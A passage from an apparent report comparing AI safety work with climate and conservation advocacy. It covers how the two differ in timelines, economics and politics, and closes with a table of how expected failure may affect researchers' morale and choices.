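This uncertainty may make the work harder to bear, since conservationists who were satisfied with their own contribution tended to be less distressed. An alignment researcher with no equivalent of a population count may struggle to judge whether she has contributed anything. She can still finish a paper or an experiment and have colleagues praise it, but a conservationist can also see the birds she is working to protect.

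### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

People who compare AI safety with climate change mostly agree that AI's speed is an important difference. Second Thoughts advises a "long game" of building organisations, relationships with politicians and public support, partly because the serious risks were some years away. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, and climate advocates who felt overwhelmed in the 1970s had decades to benefit from the fall in price. The advice to play a long game is sound if the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are right, but on those of Lifland and colleagues the work would have had to start years ago.

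Chatonsky wants an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The IPCC takes several years over each main report, but he wants the AI panel to publish assessments perhaps every six months because AI changes so quickly. He calls the IPCC the most successful institutional response to a complex global risk, whereas Glavovic and colleagues wanted to halt its assessments because governments were not acting on them. A faster panel could give governments better information, but could not make them use it. Chatonsky, who invests in AI companies, expects them to resist binding limits.

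The economics of the two problems also differ. Renewable power has become cheap enough for companies to buy it even if they do not care about the climate, but Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* adds that restraint is harder to argue for with AI because it may bring large benefits, whereas nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer.

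Other differences favour AI safety. Greenhouse gases come from billions of emitters, while a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen or two governments control the most advanced AI. Second Thoughts predicts that safety measures will cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy system, and notes that many people in the AI industry admit the danger, whereas few in the fossil fuel industry did for decades. Researchers who judge AI politics by the failure of climate politics may therefore be too pessimistic, although the AI companies are competing hard with one another.

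Climate advocates have misjudged who is willing to act. Many of them long saw China as an obstacle because it refused binding targets and helped cause the collapse of the Copenhagen summit. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. It is still the largest emitter. The paper warns people in AI safety against writing off countries as permanent adversaries. Doing so resembles writing off a species too early, because advocates who refuse to talk to a government will never find out whether it would have cooperated.

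The same writer is less hopeful that disasters will prompt action. Many climate advocates believed that a big enough crisis would force governments to act, but Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 brought no change in proportion to the problem. Interest in the Hugging Face attack seemed to be fading in the same way, as people went from shock to arguing that it was not serious, and then to other news. AI safety researchers who expect a warning disaster to save them from failure may be as disappointed as the climate advocates were.

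### How the differences could change each effect

No study seems to have tested whether these differences change how AI safety researchers respond to expected failure. The entries below are therefore inferences from climate science and conservation biology. Where there are arguments for both directions, the entry gives the more likely one. The entries on timelines apply to people who believe the short forecasts, and the entries on all-or-nothing outcomes apply to people who share Yudkowsky's view of what failure would mean.

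| Possible effect of expecting failure | Short timelines | All-or-nothing outcomes | Funding and employers | Progress that is hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It puts off newcomers | Strengthen: long training looks pointless | Reverse: the higher stakes may attract people | Weaken: AI companies offer jobs | Strengthen: newcomers hear of few successes |
| It wears people down | Strengthen: overwork seems justified | Strengthen: there is no partial success to take comfort in | Weaken: jobs at companies may be more secure | Strengthen: people cannot tell whether they are helping |
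| People who are worn down leave | Reverse: they may stay for a final effort | Weaken: other work seems trivial | Strengthen: companies want their skills for other work | Strengthen: they see no results to stay for |
| Researchers switch from prevention to adaptation | Weaken: there is little time to prepare | Reverse: nobody can adapt to extinction | Weaken: companies mostly need work on their own models | Strengthen: protective measures are easier to count |
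| Researchers turn to advocacy | Strengthen: research may finish too late | Strengthen: only prevention matters | Weaken: employees may fear for their jobs | Strengthen: they cannot show that research will be enough |
| People give up on promising approaches too early | Strengthen: there is no time to correct a low estimate | Weaken: even a long shot seems worth trying | Strengthen: a few donors make the decisions | Strengthen: no count exposes the mistake |
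| Doomism reduces effort | Strengthen: it is easier to believe that it is too late | Strengthen: a missed target leaves nothing to save | Weaken: salaries give people a reason to continue | Strengthen: there is no falling projection to set against it |
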